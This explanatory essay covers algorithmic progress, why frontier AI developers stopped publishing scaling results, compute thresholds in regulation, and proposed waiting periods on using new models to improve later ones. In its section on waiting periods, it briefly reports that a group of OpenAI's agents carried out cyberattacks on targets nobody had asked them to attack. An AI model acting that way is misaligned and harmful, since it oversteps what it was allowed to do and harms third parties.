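Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At the rate DeepSeek reported for V3, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $160 million, less than 2 percent of that spending. Most of the rest must have gone to serving customers, running experiments and training other models. A rival that learned all of Anthropic's current methods would still lack the compute to discover the next ones as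 quickly as Anthropic.

### How fast do methods improve?

Estimates of the yearly improvement differ widely, partly because they measure different things:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for the same performance | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | 3.5 times | Shared progress only, 2022–2025 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | about 6 times | Scores on many benchmarks |
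| MIRI, 2025 | 16–60 times | Catching up to earlier models, 2023–2025 |

The sixfold estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 study by Epoch AI. Epoch's later summary of the evidence, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, says that the true rate could be ten times a year or more, and that all the estimates depend on limited data and questionable statistical assumptions.

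The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It tracks the models that reached each level of performance with the least compute. Those models can learn from the outputs of stronger ones, which the leader had to build without such help. A reader on LessWrong argued that 16 to 60 times a year was therefore too high for algorithmic progress, but that 3 times was too low because it left out improvements after pretraining. A rate between the two is the most plausible, and Epoch AI's sixfold estimate is a reasonable middle figure.

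### How both sides can be right

Kaplan seems to contradict Mertens and colleagues about what made the best models better, partly because they cover different periods. Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025, when reasoning models were new. Kaplan was writing 20 months later, after reinforcement learning had become much more important.

Anthropic's figures show how much models can improve after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Companies used different settings and test texts, so small differences mean little, but 12 points is substantial. A regression that leaves out o3 doesn't capture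 that improvement.

The regression also has trouble detecting private methods, because it gives each developer one fixed effect for the whole period. If Anthropic found a much better method in late 2024 and told nobody, the regression would count part of the gain as a quality of one model and spread the rest over all of Anthropic's models, including the older ones. Overestimating the model's compute would hide the discovery completely, because the model's performance would seem to come from its size.

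People also disagree about what counts as an algorithm. Many estimates of algorithmic progress include both better data and better models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data brought a 12-fold gain and better models only a 3.7-fold gain. The experiments were tiny by current standards, so they probably understate the gains from methods that work best at scale. They also used only public data, and leading companies may have improved their private collections more.

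Conversely, engineering progress can be mistaken for growth in computing power. As chips get faster, developers need new software to use the added capacity. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a company that uses the same percentage of its chips' capacity as a year earlier while training larger models. An outsider would record growth in compute and no algorithmic progress, although the company's engineers needed new techniques to maintain that percentage.

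How much of a leader's advantage is knowledge depends on how quickly methods spread to competitors, so even perfect measurements of progress would not settle the question. Suppose the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and everyone's methods improve sixfold. Methods then account for 56 percent of progress, measured in orders of magnitude. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and learns each method three months late, the delay is equivalent to a further 6^0.25 ≈ 1.6-fold difference in compute. On the same scale, knowledge accounts for only 16 percent of the gap between the two companies.

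### What the lags imply about secret knowledge

The lags measured in 2026 allow a rough estimate of what the leaders knew and their followers did not. A follower's disadvantage, expressed as compute, is

disadvantage = compute ratio × knowledge ratio / distillation gain

Assume that the leader has ten times the follower's training compute, that distillation is worth a factor of three, and that the leader's compute grows fourfold a year. If methods improve sixfold, its effective compute grows 24-fold a year. A four-month lag then equals a disadvantage of 24^(1/3) ≈ 2.9 times, so

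knowledge ratio = 2.9 × 3 / 10 ≈ 0.9

A ratio of 1 means the two developers' methods are equally good. The table shows the same calculation for other rates of improvement and for the eight-month lag that CAISI found.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Knowledge ratio, 4-month lag | Knowledge ratio, 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 6 times | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 16 times | 1.2 | 4.8 |

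The result depends heavily on the compute ratio, which is why Kaplan's disclosure matters. If the leader used only five times as much training compute as the follower, every figure in the table doubles. Outsiders who overestimate a leader's compute therefore underestimate its knowledge.

If the ratio is near 1, as general tests suggest, a leader that published all its methods would barely reduce its lead over its closest followers. Publication would still help smaller developers, most of which are further behind in knowledge. If the ratio is closer to 5, full publication could save a close follower about six months at 24-fold yearly growth, provided the follower had the chips and engineers to use the methods.

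A single scaling result would usually be worth much less than a leader's total advantage in knowledge. The Chinchilla correction, which was equivalent to having 1.6 to 3 times as much compute at GPT-3's budget, was exceptional because it fixed a mistake that most large developers were making. If most of the improvement in pretraining comes from better data, as Patel and Han found, scaling papers leave out much of what a follower most needs to know.

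## Why did leading developers stop publishing scaling results, and did that slow followers?

By 2023, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were keeping secret most of what they learned about training their best models, mainly because competitors could use the results and because faster progress could be dangerous. Their closest followers still stayed only months behind, probably because other sources of knowledge, including detailed papers from Chinese developers, made up for much of what the leaders withheld.

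### What the companies announced

OpenAI expected to publish less long before it sold a chatbot. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this, and it gave no commercial reason. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

Publishing practices changed little for several years. When Cottier studied nine large language models in 2022, their developers had almost always published the design and training settings, although they had kept the training code for five of the models private.

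OpenAI broke with this custom in March 2023, when it withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method from its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. He also said in that interview, which FOX Business cites in *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so widely.

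Anthropic explained its policy that month in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It generally did not publish research that makes models more capable, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress." The policy covered work on more efficient language models and better reinforcement learning algorithms, but not safety research. Anthropic also revealed that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it.

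Several of Anthropic's founders had helped develop the 2020 scaling laws, and the company says those results helped justify training GPT-3. They therefore knew from experience that a published trend could lead to a much larger project. But Anthropic's behavior can't show whether it cared more about slowing the whole field or staying ahead of its rivals, because either motive would lead a company to withhold much the same papers.

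Google's reasons were more plainly commercial. In early 2023 it told researchers they could publish AI papers only after it had used the findings in its products, according to a Washington Post report summarized by FOX Business. Google was worried that its papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT.

Two years later, the Financial Times reported in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) that DeepMind had tightened its rules again, with changes that included a six-month embargo on some papers and a requirement that researchers get several approvals. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). These are press accounts of internal rules, so they are weaker evidence than the public statements from OpenAI and Anthropic.

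### What OpenAI still showed about GPT-4

OpenAI did not disclose how it built GPT-4, but it published evidence that scaling laws still worked. It had trained small models with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4, fitted a power law with a floor to their losses, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss shortly after the large run began. The prediction was very accurate. OpenAI explained that it needed such forecasts because tuning a model of that size by trial and error is impractical.

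It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from a test called HumanEval. The fitted formula was

−(average of ln p) = α × C^−k

where p is the model's chance of solving a problem, C is training compute, and α and k are constants. Suppose a model trained with a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute solves 5 percent of some equally difficult problems, and one with a thousandth solves 10 percent. The negative logarithm falls from 3.00 to 2.30, or by about 23 percent. Three more tenfold increases at the same rate bring it down to 1.05, which means a success rate of about 35 percent.

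OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, divided the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions of GPT-4's performance before training ended. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

The GPT-4 Technical Report showed that scaling had remained predictable up to the size of the best model then available, which made an expensive training run look less risky to rivals. But they could not work out what such a run would cost or place their own models on the same curve, because OpenAI plotted compute as a fraction of GPT-4's and measured the loss on its own private code.

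The table compares what developers disclosed about several major models. OpenAI kept publishing trends after it stopped publishing the numbers competitors would need to reproduce them.

| Release | Model size | Training tokens | Scaling measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | Yes | Yes | Loss against compute |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | Yes | Yes | Loss against size, data and compute |
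| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | No | No | Loss against compute, without units |
| PaLM 2 (Google, 2023) | No | No | Small test models only |
| o1 (OpenAI, 2024) | No | No | Accuracy against compute, without units |
| OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 (2026) | No | No | Loss over time |

PaLM 2 fits Google's reported policy. Google published the scaling experiments when it announced the model, so its products were already benefiting from them.

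### Why a company would publish

Publishing helps companies hire. Cottier suggests that researchers gain prestige when others can check and reproduce their work, so they prefer employers who allow this. DeepMind attracted many of its early staff by promising research free from commercial pressure. It produced 12 percent of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, according to figures reported by the start-up news site Sifted.

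Papers can also convince investors and customers that a company's results are real. Some companies profit when others use their work. For example, Nvidia published its Megatron software for training large models because people who use it tend to buy Nvidia's chips.

The main commercial argument against publishing is that an AI company has trouble charging for a published idea. The standard cautionary example is the Transformer, which Google described in a 2017 paper and patented in part. Nobody paid Google for using it, as the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla points out in Xu (2026), *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"), a Chinese news report. The AI researcher Nur Ahmed contrasts this with the drug industry, where patents protect published discoveries.

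One DeepMind researcher could not imagine the company publishing the Transformer paper today, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, which cites the Financial Times. Once language models began earning billions of dollars, a leading company gained more from a few months' head start than from the prestige of a paper. It could also use high salaries and more computing power to attract researchers, even if they had to give up publishing.

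### How much do AI companies publish?

The study that Xu describes covered 317 AI companies that had been valued at over $1 billion while still private. John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science works, and colleagues counted the companies' journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints through 2025. They included a publication only if its first or corresponding author was at the company.

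The study found 2,077 publications by the companies, including 688 preprints. More than half the companies had none. The top 5 percent of companies received over 90 percent of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40 percent. But only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had produced five or more papers that met the study's criteria. In 2025 the companies accounted for about one in every thousand AI papers.

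Ioannidis considers this a problem because, without a scientific record, outsiders can't tell whether a company's claims are true. He raised the same concern in 2015 about Theranos, a blood-testing company that turned out to be fraudulent.

The study is less useful for judging how much competitors can learn, because it didn't track blog posts or technical reports, where many AI companies now present new models. OpenAI announced o1 in a blog post, and rivals could learn more about reinforcement learning from it than from most journal articles. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, argues that where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or model parameters for others to check and extend the work.

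The totals also combine many years, so they can't show that AI companies have become more secretive. Many of the 317 companies sell applications and may never have had a scaling result to withhold. Google and Meta aren't included because their shares trade publicly. The leading developers' statements and technical reports are better evidence of the change.

### Why DeepSeek kept publishing

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained the company's openness in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese technology publication 36Kr. He argued that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when a technology is changing quickly, and that even OpenAI's closed approach couldn't stop others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff and what they learned by working together.

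Liang also said that DeepSeek lost very little by publishing. He said that engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work, and that a company that shares its discoveries earns respect and becomes more attractive to join. He wanted Chinese companies to contribute to basic innovation after decades of building on inventions from elsewhere.

This reasoning makes more sense for a follower than for a leader. DeepSeek was little known outside China in 2024 and needed to recruit people who could have joined richer companies. Its leading rivals may already have known much of what it published, so it gave away less than OpenAI would have by describing GPT-4. Liang had reasons to present the policy as generous, but DeepSeek has kept publishing detailed designs since becoming famous, which supports his account.

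Other Chinese developers now publish the kind of study that made OpenAI and DeepMind influential. In March 2025 the Shanghai company StepFun described how the best learning rate and batch size change with model size and training data. It trained about 3,700 models for the study, using nearly a million GPU-hours. Repeating the work would cost about $2 million at the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips. In July Ant Group published scaling laws for mixtures of experts, based on more than 300 models.

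These papers provided some of the scaling results that OpenAI and Google had stopped publishing. In 2020 a small developer learned from OpenAI how to set up a large training run, but by 2025 it could learn this from companies in Hangzhou and Shanghai. The Chinese companies also keep some information private, including the parameters of some of Alibaba's best models.

### Cottier's forecast

In 2022 Cottier gave a 70 percent chance that the three leading developers, whoever they were, would be more closed on average in every following year than they were that year. The forecast has held so far. None of the leading developers has since described one of its best models as fully as DeepMind described Chinchilla in March 2022.

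The leading developers became more closed partly because the group's membership changed. Google merged its two main AI laboratories in 2023, and Anthropic, which generally didn't publish capability research, took the vacant place among the leaders. This would have made the group more closed on average even if every company had kept its old policy.

It is less clear that the leaders became more closed every year. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both released pretraining losses they had kept private, although they did not reveal how they had achieved them. Cottier's forecast doesn't require a steady trend, because it compares each year with 2022. One correct forecast also can't show whether 70 percent was the right level of confidence.

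Another of Cottier's predictions, more relevant to followers, was that for the next five years at least one developer would stay within a year of the best models and want to spread its capabilities. Cottier was 70 percent confident in this and suggested Meta as the candidate. Meta played that role for a time, then DeepSeek and Moonshot took over. The five years end in 2027, and so far the prediction has held.

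### Did secrecy slow followers?

In 2026, three years after OpenAI withheld GPT-4's design, the best open-weight models were still only about two to six months behind on general tests. DeepSeek's work on reinforcement learning before o1 shows that a follower can find important methods on its own. But companies also use detailed results when they can get them. Developers changed how they trained their models after the Chinchilla paper, and Mistral built a model on DeepSeek's published design. Saying that publication never mattered much is therefore too strong an explanation for the small gap.

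More likely, followers found substitutes for the unpublished results. They could hire people, read leaks, test the released models and train on their outputs. Above all, they could read one another's papers. A leader's secrecy protects a method only until another developer finds and publishes it, so a single company that publishes can undo much of the effect of several others' secrecy.

William Falcon, head of Lightning AI, which sells tools for training and running open models, argued that DeepSeek's success showed open developers needed only a few better techniques and did not have to work out OpenAI's whole recipe (Goldman, 2025, *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source*). He also expected OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google to adopt those techniques within days.

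If followers keep up mainly by using substitutes for published results, they should be further behind where those substitutes are poor. Data selection is one such area, because companies rarely publish how they choose their training data and rivals can't infer it from a model's answers. Followers do lag more on private tests than on public ones, which is consistent with this explanation. But it is only weak evidence, because models trained on tasks resembling the public tests would also do worse on private ones.

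Followers might also have been closer still if the leaders had continued to publish. The possible effect depends on how much compute the withheld method saves. If a leader's effective compute grows 24-fold a year, a follower that lacks one method is further behind by

extra lag in months = 12 × ln(compute-equivalent gain) / ln(24)

| Gain from the withheld method | Extra lag |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 0.7 months |
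| 2 times | 2.6 months |
| 3 times | 4.1 months |
| 10 times | 8.7 months |

Amodei describes most improvements as small, so withholding any one paper would usually make little difference. Withholding several could matter a good deal if followers did not find the methods themselves.

Training a model with a new method takes perhaps three months, so a follower four months behind would save only about one month if the leader published on release day. It would save more if the leader published as soon as training ended, which for GPT-4 was about seven months before release. A company a year behind could also save more.

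DeepMind's six-month embargo is long by this standard. If methods improve sixfold a year, they improve about 2.4-fold in six months, so by the time an embargoed paper appears, the leaders may have replaced its method and close followers may have found it themselves. The paper could still help universities and smaller companies. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, warned that researchers in many industries would lose access to DeepMind's work, according to The Next Web.

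Followers probably stayed close behind mainly because they had substitutes for the unpublished results. Secrecy probably delayed the closest followers by a few months at most, though nobody can measure either effect properly without knowing what the leaders withheld.

Secrecy did not guarantee Google a lead, either, because limits on publishing could protect only the discoveries it had already made. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Google's models were no longer competitive with the best American ones on tests of intelligence and coding, and that some open Chinese models had passed Google's. The report predates the release of Gemini 4, and Google had other problems, such as missed deadlines.

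### Slowing the field instead of the followers

Anthropic's stated aim was to avoid speeding up the whole field, and the lag between leaders and followers doesn't measure that. If secrecy forces every company to repeat others' experiments, leaders and followers could both slow down while the lag stays the same.

According to Goldman, Falcon believed the United States would have been further along if OpenAI had kept sharing its research, while "China would be just as far ahead." He conceded that OpenAI would have been a smaller company. Falcon sells services for open models and offered no measurements, but his argument that collaboration speeds up research is plausible.

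Withholding papers to slow the field has had no visible effect. Capabilities have advanced faster since the leading developers stopped publishing, as spending has grown and AI has begun to help with the research. They might have advanced faster still with open publication.

### What Anthropic removed in November 2026

By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also feared that outside safety evaluators working in their offices could take secrets to competitors. They sought strict control over what evaluators could publish until at least early October, according to Reuters' sources, cited by Stan (2026), *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. One proposal was to ban evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. Anthropic replied that its established evaluators decided for themselves what to publish, and OpenAI said it only wanted to remove confidential details.

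METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, is a clear example of the trade-off. METR spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at the company (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys. It also saw internal measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

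METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

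Anthropic then removed most of the best evidence to avoid helping rivals, and METR found it hard even to describe some of the removals without revealing secrets. Mowshowitz notes that the cuts included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. A rival would want that analysis because it could show which parts of research AI can already speed up and which are still bottlenecks.

Anthropic did not control the conclusions. METR could say when the company had removed something and whether a finding depended on the removed material. METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), arguing that the company's July models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. But readers have to trust METR's judgment of the missing evidence, and METR said that much of that evidence had several plausible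 interpretations.

Competitors now know from the published conclusion that a leading developer has roughly doubled its pace, that extra training compute is not the reason, and that AI assistance probably is. As with OpenAI's o1 chart, they know what to look for but not how to do it. OpenAI, which runs its own research agents, probably learned less from this than a smaller company would.

How far followers lag over the next year may show how much the missing details matter. If Anthropic keeps its doubled pace while a follower four months behind continues at the old pace, the follower will be ten months behind after a year. The lag could stay shorter if followers' AI agents speed up their research too, or if another developer publishes the details Anthropic removed.

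## Should developers have kept these results private?

The 2020 scaling laws and the Chinchilla correction would have had little lasting value as secrets. By the time AI companies began to debate slowing down in 2026, every serious competitor had long known both. Secrecy is easier to justify for methods that leading companies are discovering now, because a company can pause for safety without being overtaken only if its lead is longer than the pause. Publishing a trend without the method can preserve much of the public benefit, but it protects a leader less when rivals can cheaply test their own ideas.

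### Spending a lead on safety

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the main argument for secrecy in 2017, when most leading companies still published much of their work. He was writing about AI at or above human level and the difficulty of making it do what its designers intend. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the lead when someone builds the first such system.

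Suppose a developer has a working system but needs six more months to build and test the controls for it. It can do this work and still be first if its nearest rival is a year behind, but if the rival is only three months behind, it will lose the lead, possibly to someone less careful. Bostrom adds that the more developers are near the front, the more likely at least one is to go ahead without adequate controls. Safety measures could also make the system perform worse. If a safe version ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead could use it and stay ahead.

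Bostrom opposed complete secrecy. He thought companies should share safety methods, and that outsiders might be especially useful in safety research. Developers get constant feedback on what their systems can do, but they can more easily fool themselves about how safe those systems are. Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. In *Clopen AI*, the AI safety researcher Krakovna (2016) considered the fear of concentrated power justified.

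His argument also applies less to early research. Bostrom pointed out that information released long before the final stage of the race would probably have spread by then anyway. The papers of 2020 and 2022 fit that description, and they are too old to be the reason a follower is close behind in 2026. They could still have had a lasting effect by bringing money and companies into the field sooner. Bostrom expected a little more openness to have only a modest effect on the overall speed of AI development, but nobody has measured that effect.

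A company could therefore publish early and stop when the stakes rise, which is roughly what OpenAI did. Bostrom saw a drawback in this policy too, because if a company can stop sharing whenever it likes, its early openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI later.

### More developers near the front

*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023) reviews how biologists, nuclear scientists and computer security researchers handle dangerous information. It names the Chinchilla paper as one that may have enabled more developers to build powerful language models.

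Critics of publication worry most about the least careful developers. Even if 90 percent of developers are cautious, the other 10 percent may be the most likely to build and release a dangerous system, so publishing to everyone disproportionately helps the wrong developers. Critics also describe a race among 20 companies, all within three months of the leader. Each would feel pressure to cut back on safety work, and every company that did so would increase the pressure on the rest. Publication is also irreversible, whereas a company that withholds a result can still publish it later.

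The record only partly supports their claim about Chinchilla. The correction cut the compute needed to match GPT-3, which must have put that level of performance within reach of some additional developers, but it helped those already near the front more.

Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that their argument depends on the leading companies being relatively responsible. If they aren't, secrecy protects the wrong companies. Withholding a result isn't fully reversible either. If a company publishes a safety-relevant finding two years late, outside researchers have lost two years they could have spent working on it.

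### When publication helps with protection

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) suggest weighing the two sides by asking whether a publication will help people who want to misuse the knowledge more than people who want to prevent misuse. The answer depends partly on whether potential attackers would have discovered the knowledge anyway, and partly on whether an adequate defense exists.

Publishing a software flaw often favors defenders, because the maker can write a fix and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers had borrowed their attitude to publication from computer security without showing that AI is similar. If a paper makes it easier to generate convincing fake messages, for example, nobody can send out a fix that stops people from believing them.

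A scaling law doesn't fit their framework neatly. A criminal can do very little with one, since using it takes millions of dollars' worth of chips. But it doesn't identify a fault that anyone can repair. If it protects people, it does so slowly, by helping governments and researchers prepare. Its main risk is also indirect, because it can make the race between companies closer.

### What outsiders can do with a scaling law

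Published scaling laws let people outside the companies estimate what a larger training run will achieve, and they give governments a quantity to regulate, the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess the risks and report serious incidents.

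Published results help officials to see what that number means. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, compute is 120N², so

N = √(10²⁵ / 120) ≈ 290 billion parameters

D = 20N ≈ 5.8 trillion tokens

At the rate DeepSeek reported for V3, the training run would cost about $16 million. Officials can use this figure to estimate how many companies could afford to cross the threshold.

But papers on more efficient training also make a fixed compute threshold out of date. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about twice the EU's threshold, and that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴, a little over half of it. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with 126 for the first version of GPT-4. The threshold alone would cover GPT-4 but not the more capable Kimi K2.5, although the Commission can also designate models on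 other grounds.

Outsiders can check published work too, as Porian and colleagues did cheaply with OpenAI's 2020 rule. Academics could also study safety with small experiments. If a harmful behavior becomes steadily more common as models grow, they can measure it in small models and estimate at what model size it will become serious. They also need models to test, so downloadable parameters may help them more than a formula.

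Secrecy also affects rivals less than it affects the public. A rival can hire a leading developer's staff or train on its models' outputs, while a university or a regulator usually can't. Anthropic publishes little about its methods, but it still warned in July 2026 that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorized distillation, according to Seth (2026) in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

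There are good reasons to publish something, but few require a company to publish its methods. Bostrom notes that people can plan for advanced AI if they know what developers' systems can do and what the developers intend to do next. To apply its compute test, the EU needs to know how many operations a training run took, but not the learning rate. Only people who check the research itself need the technical details.

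### Publishing part of a result

Developers can choose what to release, when, and to whom. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a review board, including members of the company's safety and security teams, should consider the risks before the company releases anything. They also propose keeping findings in private repositories that record the date of each entry. This could help with recruitment, because researchers could later prove they made a finding first, even if they hadn't published it at the time.

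A company might release a trend and withhold the method, as OpenAI did with its o1 chart. Knowing that a large improvement was possible may have been enough for a rival as well prepared as DeepSeek, when experiments were still cheap. But withholding the chart would have hidden very little, because customers could use o1-preview the same day. To hide the improvement, OpenAI would have had to hold back the product as well.

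Selective release works better when rivals can't easily act on the trend. For example, the pretraining losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 showed the public that progress had sped up sharply but revealed little about how competitors could match it.

Delaying publication suits methods that close rivals would soon discover anyway. Forecasters can still use an old scaling law if the trend continues, but an official deciding whether a company may begin a training run next month needs current figures.

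A company can share its results privately with evaluators or a government. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows the value of doing so, though the public has to trust METR's reading of the evidence that Anthropic removed. Private sharing also creates more places where a secret can leak. Bostrom raises a different concern for companies, that the more clearly a government can see what a developer's systems can do, the more easily it can take the developer over.

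*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) comes from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and recommends policy. Among other measures, it proposes requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 25 percent, on work whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. This is meant to increase safety research without asking auditors to decide what counts as safety. Companies would have less reason to use this compute to make their models more capable, because they would be giving the results to their competitors.

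### What a waiting period costs a leader

Bostrom's argument about spending a lead on safety became a practical matter in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and because a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thought even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

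Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation, including a speed limit on AI's role in improving AI. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future ones. Amodei suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*) and would let a government agency extend it substantially.

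The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were about four months behind the leaders on Epoch AI's general index in early 2026. A wait of 60 to 90 days equals half to three-quarters of that gap. During the wait, the leader's researchers would have to work with an older model, while a follower not subject to the law could use its own newest model. The table shows how far ahead the leader's research model would remain, assuming 30-day months and steady improvement in models.

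| Follower's lag | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 46 days ahead | level | 30 days behind |
| 4 months | 106 days ahead | 60 days ahead | 30 days ahead |
| 8 months | 226 days ahead | 180 days ahead | 150 days ahead |

With a four-month lag, the leader stays ahead throughout the proposed wait. If knowledge spread faster and the lag fell to two months, a 60-day wait would erase its lead, and after a 90-day wait the follower's researchers would have the better AI. The lags are based on release dates, so a leader that finishes its models well before releasing them may have a longer lead than the table suggests.

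Publication can shorten the lag in this way. If the leader's effective compute is growing 24-fold a year, a method equivalent to doubling compute would move a follower that lacks it forward by about 2.6 months. Once the follower had trained a model with the published method, the four-month lag could fall to about six weeks, which is less than a 60-day wait. Publishing a major discovery could therefore reduce a leader's lead by about as much as a waiting period does.

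Repeated waits could cause a total delay longer than any single wait. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait after each new frontier model would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The four-month delay is still about as long as the leaders' current advantage. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. All these figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI will speed up research.

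If a leader slowed down, its lead wouldn't necessarily shrink by the full length of the delay, because followers that depend on it would slow down too. Lifland and colleagues point out that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies will have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. A follower that got half its progress from the leader in these ways would slow down by half as much as the leader did.

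Anthropic has started with shorter delays of its own. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and that period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also postponed pretraining its next model from November to at least January. Amodei called this six-week delay "very substantial" (quoted in Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). According to a newsletter by Michael Parekh, Amodei said that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China.

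Lifland estimates that the 14-day postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks the wait would do more if the company kept it up. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour, and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85.

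The disagreement is partly about how much time safety requires. Amodei opposes a general pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and thinks careful developers can make the risks very small. The writer Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has over China. On that view, keeping scaling results private could allow a few months of caution at most. Lifland would pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed, he would have American companies continue as slowly as they could without falling behind.
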